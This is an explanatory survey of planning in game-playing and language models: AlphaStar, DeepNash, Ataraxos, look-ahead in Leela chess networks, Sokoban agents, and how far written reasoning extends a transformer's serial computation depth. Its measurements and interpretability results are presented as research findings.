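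The human data were critical. In a smaller experiment, an agent trained without them reached an Elo rating of 149, below the 418 of the game's built-in "very easy" opponent, while the full method reached 1540. Vinyals and colleagues explain that random exploration is very unlikely to find a strategy that requires a precise sequence of thousands of steps. For example, an agent that has learned to use ground units gets worse at first if it starts building aircraft.

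The final agents in Google DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) won 61 of 90 games on the official matchmaking system and earned ratings above 99.8% of ranked players. The paper describes this as play without any game restrictions. The agents used only four of the seven maps then in rotation, but human players could also exclude up to three. A bigger limitation is that the agents played under anonymous accounts, so the results don't measure how well they would resist an opponent who studied them over many games. An earlier version had won all ten games against two professionals, but a prototype that had to move a camera around the map, as people do, lost a later game to one of those professionals.

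### DeepNash in Stratego

Each Stratego player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the opponent's flag. A piece's type stays hidden until the piece fights or its movement gives it away. Games often take hundreds of moves. In *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022) trained DeepNash to play the game entirely through self-play.

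A good Stratego player has to be unpredictable, which makes learning unstable because each change in one player's habits gives the other a reason to change too. DeepNash's training settles this by adjusting the reward r for the player's own action a to

r − η · log(π(a) / π_ref(a)),

with the opposite adjustment for the opponent's actions. This penalizes departures from a reference policy π_ref. Once learning has settled, the resulting policy becomes the new reference and the process repeats. In the exact version of the method, the sequence approaches a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by deviating.

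DeepNash won 42 of 50 games on the website Gravon and ranked third there. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), who developed a later Stratego system, argue in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* that these results overstate its strength. Most strong players had left Gravon by then, and DeepNash's opponents didn't know they were playing a program with a fixed strategy. At a demonstration during the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 games and lost 9, losing to most of the highest-ranked players it met. It can therefore fairly be called an expert player, but it wasn't as strong as the best humans.

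DeepNash's known weaknesses come partly from the length of the games. The network gave obvious blunders a small probability, and an opponent could make neutral moves until one occurred. Perolat and colleagues therefore removed moves with probabilities below 3%. They also added a check that looked two steps ahead and rejected moves that seemed to be clear mistakes. This check, a small exception to playing without search, affected less than 1.5% of turns on Gravon.

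### Memory without look-ahead

OpenAI Five and AlphaStar carry information forward in a long short-term memory (LSTM), a type of recurrent network. At each step it combines its previous internal state m with the new observation o:

m_t = f(m_{t−1}, o_t),

and the network chooses its action from m_t. If an enemy hero walks out of view, the state can still register where it went. The update uses only the past and present, so the memory can keep successive actions consistent even though the program never generates or compares possible futures.

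Training traced the effects of OpenAI Five's memory, an LSTM, directly over only 16 steps at a time, or about two seconds of play. Learning about longer-term effects had to come through the value network, which could learn that a situation was promising and pass credit back to the actions that led there.

DeepNash's convolutional network instead receives the last 40 moves as input, along with what the rules imply about each piece. This was sometimes not enough. If a player passes up a chance to attack a known Marshal, the highest piece, with an unknown piece, the unknown piece is probably not the Spy, which can capture the Marshal. After 40 moves, that evidence is no longer in the input, so Perolat and colleagues added hand-written rules to record such deductions for the rest of the game. Their experience suggests that long-term coherence depends on keeping the right information, whether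 in a recurrent state or a separate record.

An agent for the online strategy game Generals.io is further evidence that recurrence isn't necessary. Players expand their territory on a partly hidden map and try to capture the enemy's base. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) gave a transformer a record of important sightings and the opponent's army and land totals over the last 512 turns. The transformer learned by PPO from wins and losses alone, with no human games, even though self-play games averaged about 730 turns. In early training, the two bases started close together because a random player would hardly ever capture a distant one.

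After seven days of training on four graphics processors, the Generals.io agent finished first in all ten weekly rankings during a two-month trial. It beat the two highest-rated human players 189–67 and 32–18. Not every long game therefore requires the human data that AlphaStar needed, though Generals.io is much simpler than StarCraft II.

### Planning or habits that fit together

Capturing a neutral castle in Generals.io takes 40 to 50 units, and the castle then produces one unit every two turns. The player needs 80 to 100 turns to recover those units and is weaker in the meantime. A person might plan the capture by working out when the opponent could attack. A policy can instead learn that capturing castles in certain situations tends to lead to wins, provided that it later defends the castle and uses the extra units. Training rewards these behaviors in combination, so the policy learns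 ones that work together.

One of DeepNash's bluffs could have developed in the same way. It chased a strong enemy piece with a Scout, one of the weakest pieces, as if the Scout were the Marshal. The opponent sent a Spy to capture the supposed Marshal and lost the Spy. Perolat and colleagues say they use words such as "bluffing" for convenience, as a human observer might. Training only needs to have reinforced moving a hidden Scout like a Marshal because this wins more games when opponents have reason to fear a real Marshal.

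OpenAI Five also shows how closely habits can depend on each other. Fixed rules originally controlled "buyback", and when Berner and colleagues suddenly gave the network control of it, the network used it badly. The rest of its strategy then began to adapt to games where everyone misused it, and its overall skill fell. The researchers avoided this by introducing the new control gradually. An agent that recalculated its plan from the consequences of each action would presumably have been less prone to relearn unrelated behaviour.

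There is some evidence that OpenAI Five did more than react to the immediate situation. Berner and colleagues trained small networks to predict from its LSTM state which enemy buildings each hero would soon help to destroy. In the first game against OG, the predictions for two heroes rose as they attacked a tower, then fell to zero when opponents chased them away. Training these networks didn't change the LSTM, so its state already contained the information they used. But a spectator can also foresee an attack from the heroes' positions, and predicting one future doesn't require comparing it with others.

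Habits learned in training are therefore enough to explain the strategic behaviour in these reports, though the reports don't rule out planning within the network. OpenAI Five did search explicitly before each game, when the teams chose their heroes, but not during play. A program compared the 4,900,896 possible line-ups using the network's predicted chances of winning, assuming the other team would reply with its best choices.

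### Adding search to Stratego

Perolat and colleagues left search out of DeepNash because existing methods couldn't handle so much hidden information. A poker opponent in Texas hold'em has one of 1,326 possible hands, while there are more than 10^33 ways to arrange a player's Stratego pieces. Sokota and colleagues found a way around this for their program Ataraxos, which they first reported in November 2025. It learns by self-play, like DeepNash, and then searches before each move:

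1. A belief network, trained on self-play games, guesses the types of the opponent's hidden pieces. The program draws many complete guesses from it.
2. For each candidate move, the program plays the game forward from these guesses, using the trained policy for both sides.
3. After up to 40 moves it stops and uses the value network's estimate. The average over these continuations gives the candidate a value q(a).
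4. The program adjusts the move probabilities in the current position and draws its move from the result.

The last step resembles one more round of training, applied to a single decision. It chooses the probabilities π that maximize

the sum over moves a of π(a) · q(a) − 0.02 · KL(π, π_net) − 0.002 · KL(π, π_rand).

KL(π, π′) is the sum over moves a of π(a) · log(π(a) / π′(a)), and it measures how far π departs from π′. The first penalty keeps the probabilities close to the trained policy π_net, and the much smaller second one keeps them a little random. With the first penalty alone, the solution would make π(a) proportional to π_net(a) · exp(q(a) / 0.02). Raising a move's value by 0.02 would then multiply its probability relative to any other move's by about 2.7, so a move that the network rates very unlikely would need a clearly higher value to become more probable than a likely one.

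Sokota and colleagues measured what the search adds:

| Version of Ataraxos | Seconds per move | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 0.004 | 2095 |
| 200 continuations, 10 moves deep | 0.26 | 2169 |
| 1,000 continuations, 40 moves deep | 1.26 | 2218 |
| Same, guessing pieces as if the opponent had moved at random | 1.07 | 2148 |
| Same, without the penalty for leaving the trained policy | 1.26 | 1733 |

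The full search adds 123 points, for an expected score of 67% against the network alone, and takes about 300 times as long. Without the penalty (last row), the program chooses moves that exploit peculiarities of its own network, which plays the opponent in every continuation. These moves do badly against anyone else. Poker search had a similar problem when it assumed that the opponent had followed the expected strategy.

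Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, and won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. Counting draws as half, that is a score of 85%, which corresponds to a lead of about 300 Elo points. If the 123 points from search carried over to this match, the network alone would still have been about 180 points ahead, enough for a score of around 74%. This is a rough estimate from few games, and Sokota and colleagues warn that Elo is an imperfect measure for a game with so much randomness. Search was probably not the main reason for Ataraxos's lead over DeepNash either. Sokota and colleagues report that training Ataraxos cost less than $8,000, compared with their estimate of at least $3 million for DeepNash, so better training methods clearly made a large difference.

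Results in Barrage, a version of Stratego with eight pieces a side, are more direct. The network without search won all three of its 50-game matches against leading players, with 91 wins, 50 losses and 9 draws in total. Its closest win was 26–21, with 3 draws, against Niemeijer. The version with search then beat him 31–14, with 5 draws. The improvement could be chance, but Niemeijer had already had 50 games to study a similar opponent. In the Chinese card game dou dizhu, too, the network alone beat the best earlier program, and adding search increased its lead.

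Search can therefore help in games with hidden information, but it isn't necessary for beating top players. It helped Ataraxos less than it helped Leela's T82 in chess, where it added 440 to 566 rating points, though ratings from different games are only loosely comparable. The gain may be smaller partly because Ataraxos's search imitates a single training update, which limits how much it can benefit from extra time.

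There is no such comparison for the real-time games. OpenAI Five had about 0.13 seconds between actions, and its training games ran at roughly half normal speed, so it could not have played out many futures before each action. Generals.io would be easier to test, because Straka and colleagues' simulator can run more than 40 million turns a second on one graphics processor and players have half a second for each move.

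## Look-ahead inside one forward pass and its limits

A searchless network might still work out some future moves inside its forward pass. Researchers call this learned look-ahead. They test for it by changing the numbers inside a trained network and measuring how its output changes. Most of the evidence comes from Leela's chess networks and agents that play the puzzle game Sokoban.

### Three tests for future moves

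Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied Leela's T82, which they describe as a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. The network keeps a list of numbers, called activations, for each of the 64 squares and updates it at every layer. At the end, it scores each move from the activations of the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might also store future moves in the activations of the squares those moves involve.

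They needed positions where rules of thumb fail, so from 900,000 Lichess puzzles they kept about 22,500 that T82 solves and a smaller, weaker Leela network does not. In one of these, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black's pawn takes it, and White's rook gives mate on h4. Each side's moves count separately, so the rook move is the third in this line.

Their first test, activation patching, has three steps:

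1. Make a small change to the board, such as removing a piece, that changes T82's preferred move but has little effect on the weaker network.
2. Run T82 on the altered board and save its activations.
3. Run T82 on the original board, but at one layer replace the activations of one square with the saved ones.

If patching a square lowers the probability of the right move, that square held information the network needed. Jenner and colleagues measured the loss in log odds, log(p / (1 − p)). At layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands reduced the log odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. They compared this with the other squares, leaving out the altered square and the first move's landing square, which matter for obvious reasons. Patching the most sensitive other square in each puzzle reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on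 average, enough to lower 50% to 37%.

The second test removes connections. An attention head is a part of a transformer that copies information between squares, and each head in T82 has 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights that control how much information each square receives from each other square. One head in layer 12 often carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Setting that single weight to zero reduced the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect.

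Some other heads connect squares that a knight, bishop or rook could travel between. In puzzles where the third move was by a rook, for example, Jenner and colleagues stopped the rook heads from carrying information out of the square where the rook would land. Across the three piece types, such interventions reduced the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. So the network seems to compute some of what a piece would do from a square it has not yet reached.

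The third test trains a probe, a small classifier that tries to read a particular fact from the activations. This probe predicts where the third move will land. It gives each square y the score

(U · h_y) · (V · h_1),

plus a constant, where h_y and h_1 are the activations on y and on the first move's landing square, and U and V are matrices fitted to examples. The highest-scoring square was correct in 92% of puzzles after layer 12. On a copy of the network with random weights, the same kind of probe reached only 15%, so the probe did not work out most of the answers by itself.

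The first two tests are stronger evidence than the probe, because a network can contain information that it never uses. Together, the three are good evidence that T82 uses future moves to choose its move in these puzzles, but they don't show how often it does so in ordinary positions. The selection also favoured sacrifices. The opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move in 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original set. The effects are weaker in puzzles where the reply lands on a different square.

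### Longer lines and rival moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these tests to the fifth and seventh moves. Probes predicted the seventh move's landing square better than chance, but with low accuracy, and Cruz puts the network's limit at around that distance. A mate in four is seven moves long, counting both sides, so this limit is consistent with BT4's lower accuracy on longer mates, although BT4 is a newer and stronger network.

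The head that carries information back from the third move also carries it back from the fifth and seventh. How much it carries depends on which moves land on the same square. The effect is strong when the opponent captures on the square the player has just moved to and the player's next move lands elsewhere. It is weak when the player's next move captures on the square of the opponent's reply. The same patterns matter early and late in a line, which suggests that the network reuses one mechanism at several distances.

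Cruz also found signs that T82 evaluates more than one line. In 609 puzzles with two good first moves, the network gave each about half of its probability. Interfering with the third move of one line often raised the probability of the other line's first move. This would be expected if the network compared where the two lines lead. But Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't establish whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

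In BT4, different candidate moves depend on largely separate parts of the computation. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* breaks the network's activity into many features, each responding to something fairly specific, such as an enemy knight or a square a bishop can reach. For each candidate move, Lin and colleagues identified the features that most affect its probability and traced how these features influence one another. They call the result a reasoning pathway.

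They compared the pathways of BT4's two most probable moves, using the 100 most influential features of each. They measured overlap as the number of shared features divided by the number of distinct features across both sets. The overlap averaged 7.05%, or about 13 shared features, but fell to 1.63%, or about 3 features, when BT4 strongly favored one move. Random sets would overlap by 0.17%. When the network was confident, removing a feature changed later features in the same pathway by 67.1% on average, but features in the rival pathway by only 1.8%.

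BT4 therefore seems to assess candidate moves in parallel. This suits a network with a fixed number of layers, because examining more moves side by side doesn't require more layers, while following one line further takes additional steps. But the separate pathways for these moves need not represent future positions. In the mate in one that BT4 misses, the queen's capture on h7 is mate partly because Black's rook does not defend that square. When Lin and colleagues copied a feature for squares defended by an enemy rook onto h7, the probability of the mating move fell from 28.75% to 9.32%. This shows that the network uses information about defenders on the current board, which it could do without simulating Black's reply.

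### Solutions that the last layers override

A network can find the right move partway through a forward pass and still play a different one. Sandmann and colleagues applied T82's final output step to the activations at earlier layers, which shows the move the network would choose if it stopped there. In one tournament, the network was rated 1117 when stopped three layers early, 1670 when stopped one layer early, and 2268 when run in full.

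They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer favored the right first move but the final output did not. In each puzzle, the full network found the player's remaining moves once the correct first move had been played. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of these puzzles, and in 68.3% the network replaced the right move with a quiet one. Nearly half of the solutions ended in checkmate.

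An earlier layer might find such a move just by favouring checks and captures, because most of the solutions begin with one. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the three look-ahead tests on these lost solutions and got results similar to those on solved puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects. They also looked at puzzles where patching showed look-ahead and the right move still ranked first one layer before the end. Removing the single attention weight used in the second test displaced the right move in 29.9% of these. Look-ahead was therefore necessary for some of the lost solutions, but simpler preferences or other look-ahead components may also have supported the others.

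To find out why the last layers rejected these moves, the researchers measured how each layer's preferences affected quantities such as king safety and threats. Later layers gave more weight to safety. The researchers then added a fixed set of numbers to the network's activations one layer before the end, which reduced the weight it gave to the opponent's threats. They chose these numbers using other puzzles, and the change recovered 71.7% of the 8,648 lost solutions. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the success rate rose from 88.6% to 92.4%.

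This is good evidence that excessive caution caused many of the mistakes. But the steered network also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before, so steering does more than uncover finished solutions. It also makes the network play more boldly, and bold moves succeed more often in puzzles than in games. The recovery rate therefore does not measure the share of mistakes in which the network had already calculated the winning line.

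The last layer adds almost 600 rating points in games, so its caution is not simply a defect. The lost solutions probably come from positions that are rare in training, where a generally useful preference for safety leads to the wrong move. Leela's search can recover them if it examines enough positions, but this takes longer because the final layer gives the right move a low probability.

### Plans in Sokoban

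The player in Sokoban pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so pushing a box into a corner can make the level unsolvable. Arthur Guez and colleagues designed an agent for such tasks in *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019). The agent has a recurrent memory arranged like the board, and it runs its network several times before each action. They gave it no search program or model of the game's rules, and relied on ordinary reward-based training to produce any useful planning.

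Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, examined a three-layer version that runs three times per action. They count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by their predicted consequences and uses the result to guide what it does.

Bush and colleagues trained probes to read, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. Drawn as arrows on the board, these readings usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, often several at once. In some levels the agent first formed a short route that turned out to be blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When the agent was made to wait five steps before moving, which gave it 15 extra runs of the network, its early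 plans better predicted what it later did.

The researchers then changed the plans directly, in levels they had built with a short and a long route. They altered the agent's activations to mark the short route as unused and the long one as the way to go. When they changed the third layer, the agent walked the long way in 98.8% of attempts, compared with 27.8% for random changes of similar size. It pushed a box the long way in 80.6% of attempts, compared with 4.1% for random changes. The plans therefore control the agent's behaviour, at least in these specially designed levels.

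Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out part of the mechanism in a recurrent Sokoban network. Parts of its memory store the direction in which the network will push a box from each square. Learned connections extend these paths one square at a time, in a way that matches how a push moves a box, so the network has learned part of the game's rules. When a path runs into an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase its last few steps, so another path can take its place. This resembles backtracking in ordinary search programs.

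Extra time helps such an agent most on hard levels. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports that waiting eight steps began to help within the first 70 million steps of training. The benefit then grew on hard levels but shrank on medium ones, perhaps because the agent had learned to solve those without waiting. The agent also sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level, which gives it more time to compute.

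These agents don't have to finish planning within one forward pass. Their memory carries an unfinished plan into the next run of the network and the next action, so the total amount of planning can grow during a level.

### Rhymes in a language model

A language model writes one token at a time, but a rhyming couplet is easier to write if the writer knows the last word in advance. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes couplets. The first line of one couplet ended in "grab it". Features for possible rhymes, including "rabbit" and "habit", were active before the model began the second line. The model normally ended that line with "rabbit", but when the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, it wrote a different line that ended in "habit".

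The future word thus affected the words leading up to it. This planning is simpler than the Sokoban agent's, because the model only needs to choose a suitable word to aim for and then write toward it one word at a time. It doesn't need to generate and compare several complete lines.

### When look-ahead becomes search

A network can represent a future move without having a general search procedure. It might have learned that a certain arrangement of pieces usually leads to a knight sacrifice followed by a rook mate, and activate its representations of both moves together. A search procedure would apply the rules to any move, work out the resulting position, and repeat from there. It would then choose a move by comparing different lines.

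The Sokoban agents come fairly close to explicit search. They extend paths using a learned version of the game's rules, abandon paths that fail, and do better when given more time. Bush and colleagues also give examples of their agent forming plans in kinds of levels it never saw in training, with extra boxes or with walls that appear and disappear.

The evidence that T82 uses a general search procedure is weaker. The network represents future moves and seems to compare two lines of play, but the strength of its main look-ahead mechanism depends on which of the moves' squares coincide, and some components respond mainly to checkmates. A general search procedure would be less likely to treat these cases differently. The known results fit a collection of learned tactics, some of which reach several moves ahead. Cruz suggests testing the network on positions unlike those in its training and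 under slightly altered rules. If the same mechanism still identified the right future moves, that would be better evidence of a general procedure.

### Circuit depth

A transformer's fixed number of layers would limit even a perfect search procedure inside a single forward pass. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) use circuit depth, a standard idea from the theory of computation, to make this limit precise in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*.

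A circuit breaks a computation into simple operations, called gates, with at most two inputs each. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Adding eight numbers one after another takes seven steps. A circuit can instead add them in four pairs, then add the four sums in two pairs, and then add the last two sums, which takes only three steps, or log₂ 8. Depth therefore measures how long a computation takes with unlimited parallel processors. The definition also limits the circuit's size, because otherwise a huge table of answers could replace any computation.

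Some tasks that look sequential have shortcuts. Suppose each card in a large numbered set has another card's number written on it, and the task is to find where a chain of 1,024 steps ends. Following the chain one card at a time takes 1,024 steps. With enough processors, one can work out where two steps lead from every card, then four, then eight, and finish in ten rounds.

For other tasks, no one knows such a shortcut. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of planning in a Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions whose results are partly random. Let r(s,a) be the immediate reward for action a in state s, and P(s′ | s,a) the probability that it leads to state s′. With a fixed number of stages, the value of a state at stage t is

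V_t(s) = the maximum over a of [r(s,a) + the sum over s′ of P(s′ | s,a) · V_{t+1}(s′)].

The usual method starts at the last stage and works back, and each stage needs the values from the one after it. Computer scientists widely believe, but have not proved, that no circuit of low depth and reasonable size can solve every such problem. The belief rests on the conjecture that some problems an ordinary computer can solve efficiently gain little from parallel processors.

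### The bound for Gemma 3 27B

A neural network is itself a large circuit, so counting along its longest path gives an upper bound on its depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues did this by hand for Gemma 3, a family of language models that Google has published. A layer that attends to T tokens has a depth of at most

45 + 7 · log₂ D + 2 · log₂ H + log₂ F + 2 · log₂ T.

D, H and F are the sizes of different lists of numbers inside the layer. The logarithms come from adding up the numbers in each list in pairs. In the version with 27 billion parameters, D is 5,376, H is 128 and F is 21,504. Their logarithms, rounded up, are 13, 7 and 15, so the first four terms come to 45 + 91 + 14 + 15 = 165.

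The model has 62 layers, and the total is as follows:

- Ten layers attend to the whole input. They contribute 10 × (165 + 2 · log₂ T), or 1,650 + 20 · log₂ T.
- The other 52 attend only to a limited stretch of recent text. Each has a depth of 185, so they contribute 9,620.
- Reading in a token and scoring the possible next tokens add 52.

The bound for one forward pass is therefore 11,322 + 20 · log₂ T. For the longest input, 128,000 tokens, log₂ T rounds up to 17 and the bound is 11,662. Doubling the length of the input adds only 20, so a longer prompt barely raises the limit on steps that depend on one another.

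The bound of 11,662 counts gates in sequence, each an operation such as one addition or multiplication. A single useful inference may take a great many gates, so the bound does not mean that Gemma can plan 11,662 moves ahead. A better circuit could also compute the same function in fewer steps. For the smallest Gemma 3 model, Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a bound of 4,490. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) reduces it to 1,954 by allowing more powerful gates and arranging the operations more efficiently.

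Higher depth may not indicate more capacity for reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues calculated that a repeated adjustment handling only 16 numbers at a time adds about 12,200 to the depth of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. They regard this as a flaw in the measure, because such a small computation can't support much hidden thought.

### How written tokens lift the limit

Within a forward pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. When a language model writes a token, that token becomes part of the input to the next pass, so a result from the last layer becomes available to the first. If Gemma writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning, the longest possible chain of dependent operations grows from 11,662 in a single pass to about 11.7 million.

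Each token Gemma writes comes from a vocabulary of 262,144, so it can carry at most 18 bits to the next forward pass. Later passes can also use stored activations from earlier ones, but these feed only into higher layers, so they can't restart the computation from the bottom. A long enough chain of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the written text. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the term "opaque serial depth" for the longest stretch of computation between two points that people can read. For an ordinary transformer that reasons in words, this is the depth of a single pass.

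Search raises the limit for a chess network in a similar way. A general formula from Sheffield and colleagues gives a depth limit of roughly 900 for a network with T82's dimensions, excluding an extra component that adjusts its attention. Running 400 simulations in sequence, each of which can depend on earlier results, would raise the limit to around 360,000.

Designers can also allow a longer chain of computation without written text. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before it produces a token, which multiplies the depth by the number of loops. Other designs feed the network's internal state back into its first layer. A thousand such steps would allow as long a chain as a thousand written tokens, but people could not read the intermediate results.

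The depth of a single pass has grown slowly in standard designs. Sheffield and colleagues found no open-weight model that writes out its reasoning and has a depth above 17,000. They estimate that depth would double every three to four years at recent growth rates. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the depth of the company's frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Developers have mostly increased the number of dependent steps by having models write longer reasoning.

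### Worst cases and good approximate play

The theory of circuit depth concerns methods that must correctly solve every instance of a problem, however large. A chess network evaluates positions on a board of fixed size, most of them similar to those in its training. It only has to find a good enough move, not the exact value of a position.

In its general form, Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. Computer scientists believe no efficient method solves every level as the boards get larger. Yet small recurrent networks play well on 8-by-8 boards with four boxes, because most of these levels need far less computation than the worst case.

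Training can also replace a long calculation with a short test. For example, Leela's network recognized the fortress that Stockfish's long search misjudged. A network can learn many such tests and apply them in parallel. A network with a fixed number of layers can therefore play very well, even if perfect play would require a much longer calculation.

The limit matters more when the answer depends on every step and nothing in the starting position reveals the result. A long mating sequence in chess can be like this if one unusual defence refutes it. Outside games, a clear example is predicting exactly what an arbitrary program will print after a million steps. Unless the program has a pattern that allows a shortcut, the predictor has to carry out the steps, and a small error in an intermediate result may lead to a completely different output.

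## Language models answering at once and after written reasoning

When a problem needs a longer calculation than one forward pass allows, a language model can write down intermediate results and continue from them. Many recent models routinely reason this way before they answer, and users can often switch the reasoning off. Researchers can therefore compare a model's immediate answers with its answers after written reasoning, much as they compare a chess network with and without search.

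### A search that runs on habit

Suppose a model has to find two whole numbers that add up to 27 and multiply to 180. It might write that 10 and 17 multiply to only 170, then try 12 and 15 and find that they work. Like a search program, it has tested one candidate, rejected it and tried another. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* describes reasoning in general as self-guided search. On this view, the written steps are useful if they make the right answer more likely.

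Unlike in Monte Carlo tree search, no separate program controls the process. Every token comes from a forward pass, and the network's training determines whether the next few words propose a candidate, check it or abandon it. The model may work out the product incorrectly or give a final answer that contradicts its own checks. But it can apply the same methods to problems for which no one has written a search program.

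### Mathematics without written steps

In December 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, measured how well language models solve math problems when they must answer immediately. He rated each problem's difficulty by how long people need to solve it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered half of the problems that take people about 3.5 minutes.

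The main weakness is that a language model estimated the human times. If people need only half as long as it estimated, the figure drops to under two minutes. The estimates may also partly reflect how hard a problem is for language models, which can differ from how hard it is for people. Human time is an imperfect guide to the number of steps a problem needs. For example, a person multiplies two four-digit numbers digit by digit, while a network can work on many of the digits in parallel.

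In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 models, with reasoning disabled, on multiplying two four-digit numbers and on evaluating expressions with five to seven nested operations. Each prompt began with ten example questions with answers but no working. The table gives results for six of the models. The "filler" columns are for trials in which the numbers from 1 to 100 appeared between the question and the answer.

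| Model | Nested arithmetic | With filler | Multiplication | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 98.5% | 100.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | 61.7% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | 57.0% | 71.8% | 81.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | 32.7% | 70.6% | 77.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.2% | 26.2% | 33.2% | 30.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.9% | 16.0% | 99.3% | 99.2% |

Quick calculation evidently involves more than one ability. Qwen3.5 multiplies almost perfectly but fails on four out of five nested expressions, where each operation needs the result of the one inside it. GPT-5.5 gets nearly all of both right. If switching off its reasoning removed all of it, then a few dependent operations can fit into one forward pass. Baherwani and colleagues warn against reading the table as a ranking, because they used the models through a commercial service and couldn't control how each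 company ran its model.

### Filler text

Filler text is the same for every question, so it contains no information about the answer. Yet Greenblatt found that it raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on mathematics problems from 45% to 51%, and Baherwani and colleagues found gains of 10 to 11 percentage points for the same model.

One explanation for why filler tokens can help is that each one gives the network another place to compute before it answers. These computations run side by side through the same number of layers. According to *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026), filler therefore adds width but not depth, and can help only with work that the network can do in parallel.

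This explanation is incomplete. In one experiment on the open-weight model Qwen3-235B, Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler from receiving any information from the text before it, including the question. Multiplication still improved, so the model can't have been using the filler to compute anything about that particular question. The effect also depends on the type of filler. Counting was the most helpful filler for Claude Opus 4.5, but lists of animals or fruits reduced Qwen3.5's multiplication accuracy to almost zero because the model stopped giving its answers in the expected short form.

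The study's largest gain, from 61.7% to 91.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 on nested arithmetic, is less reliable than the others because researchers can't insert the filler themselves through that model's interface, and selection effects may have inflated the result. When Baherwani and colleagues trained Qwen3-235B by rewarding right answers after filler, the model got better at the tasks and developed strong preferences among types of filler, but gained no lasting advantage from having filler.

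### How much the written steps add

He and colleagues tested how much written reasoning contributes to the accuracy of four open-weight models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They let the models finish their reasoning, replaced the text with filler, and made the models answer immediately. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems of mixed difficulty, accuracy fell by 52 to 60 percentage points, though the models still solved 13% to 33% of the problems. On the harder 2024 AIME competition, the accuracy of the largest model, Qwen3-32B, fell by 82 points to almost zero.

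Larger models solved more of MATH-500 without reasoning, but reasoning added about the same number of points regardless of model size. So among these models, better quick answers did not reduce the benefit of reasoning.

The losses probably overstate what reasoning contributes. These models had learned to answer after reading their own reasoning, so a page of filler in its place was unfamiliar to them. A model trained to answer at once might lose less. The models are also much smaller than the leading ones, so the exact figures may not apply to those.

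When given only the first 25%, 50% and 75% of its reasoning, Qwen3-32B solved 13%, 33% and 60% of the AIME problems. These figures closely follow how often the right answer already appeared in the part it kept (16%, 38% and 68%). The last step therefore mostly picks out an answer that the reasoning has already produced. Shuffling the sentences changed the scores by at most 4.5 points, since the sentence with the answer was still intact. Shuffling the individual tokens lowered the scores as much as removing the text.

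Reasoning adds the most when each step depends on the one before. In a test by He and colleagues, Qwen3-32B was given an object's orientation and a list of rotations, and had to pick the final orientation from 60 possibilities. With four rotations, the model was right 62% of the time after reasoning and at most 3% of the time without it. With eight rotations, it was right only 29% of the time even after reasoning. Writing the steps down makes a long calculation possible, but the model can still make a mistake at any step.

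They also trained small transformers from scratch on an abstract version of this task. Networks that wrote down the result of every step solved problems with up to 128 steps, but those that wrote down fewer results, for example every second one, did no better than guessing. Similar networks kept track of about 30 steps without writing anything if training showed them the right result at every position, so two steps are not too many for one forward pass. Short written steps evidently also make a skill easier to learn.

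Some questions about code hardly need reasoning. One of Baherwani and colleagues' tasks was to count the variables that a short piece of code assigns values to, and most of the leading models were almost always right when they answered at once. Predicting the output of a program that runs through many steps is more like following the rotations, so reasoning should help much more there.

For factual questions, written reasoning can help a model combine facts or notice a contradiction, but it can't supply a fact the model never learned. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested the knowledge of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at its maximum reasoning effort and found a hallucination rate of 51%, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate measures how often a model answers wrongly when it should have admitted that it didn't know. The result shows that a model can still make many factual errors with a large reasoning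 budget, though it doesn't include a comparison with reasoning switched off.

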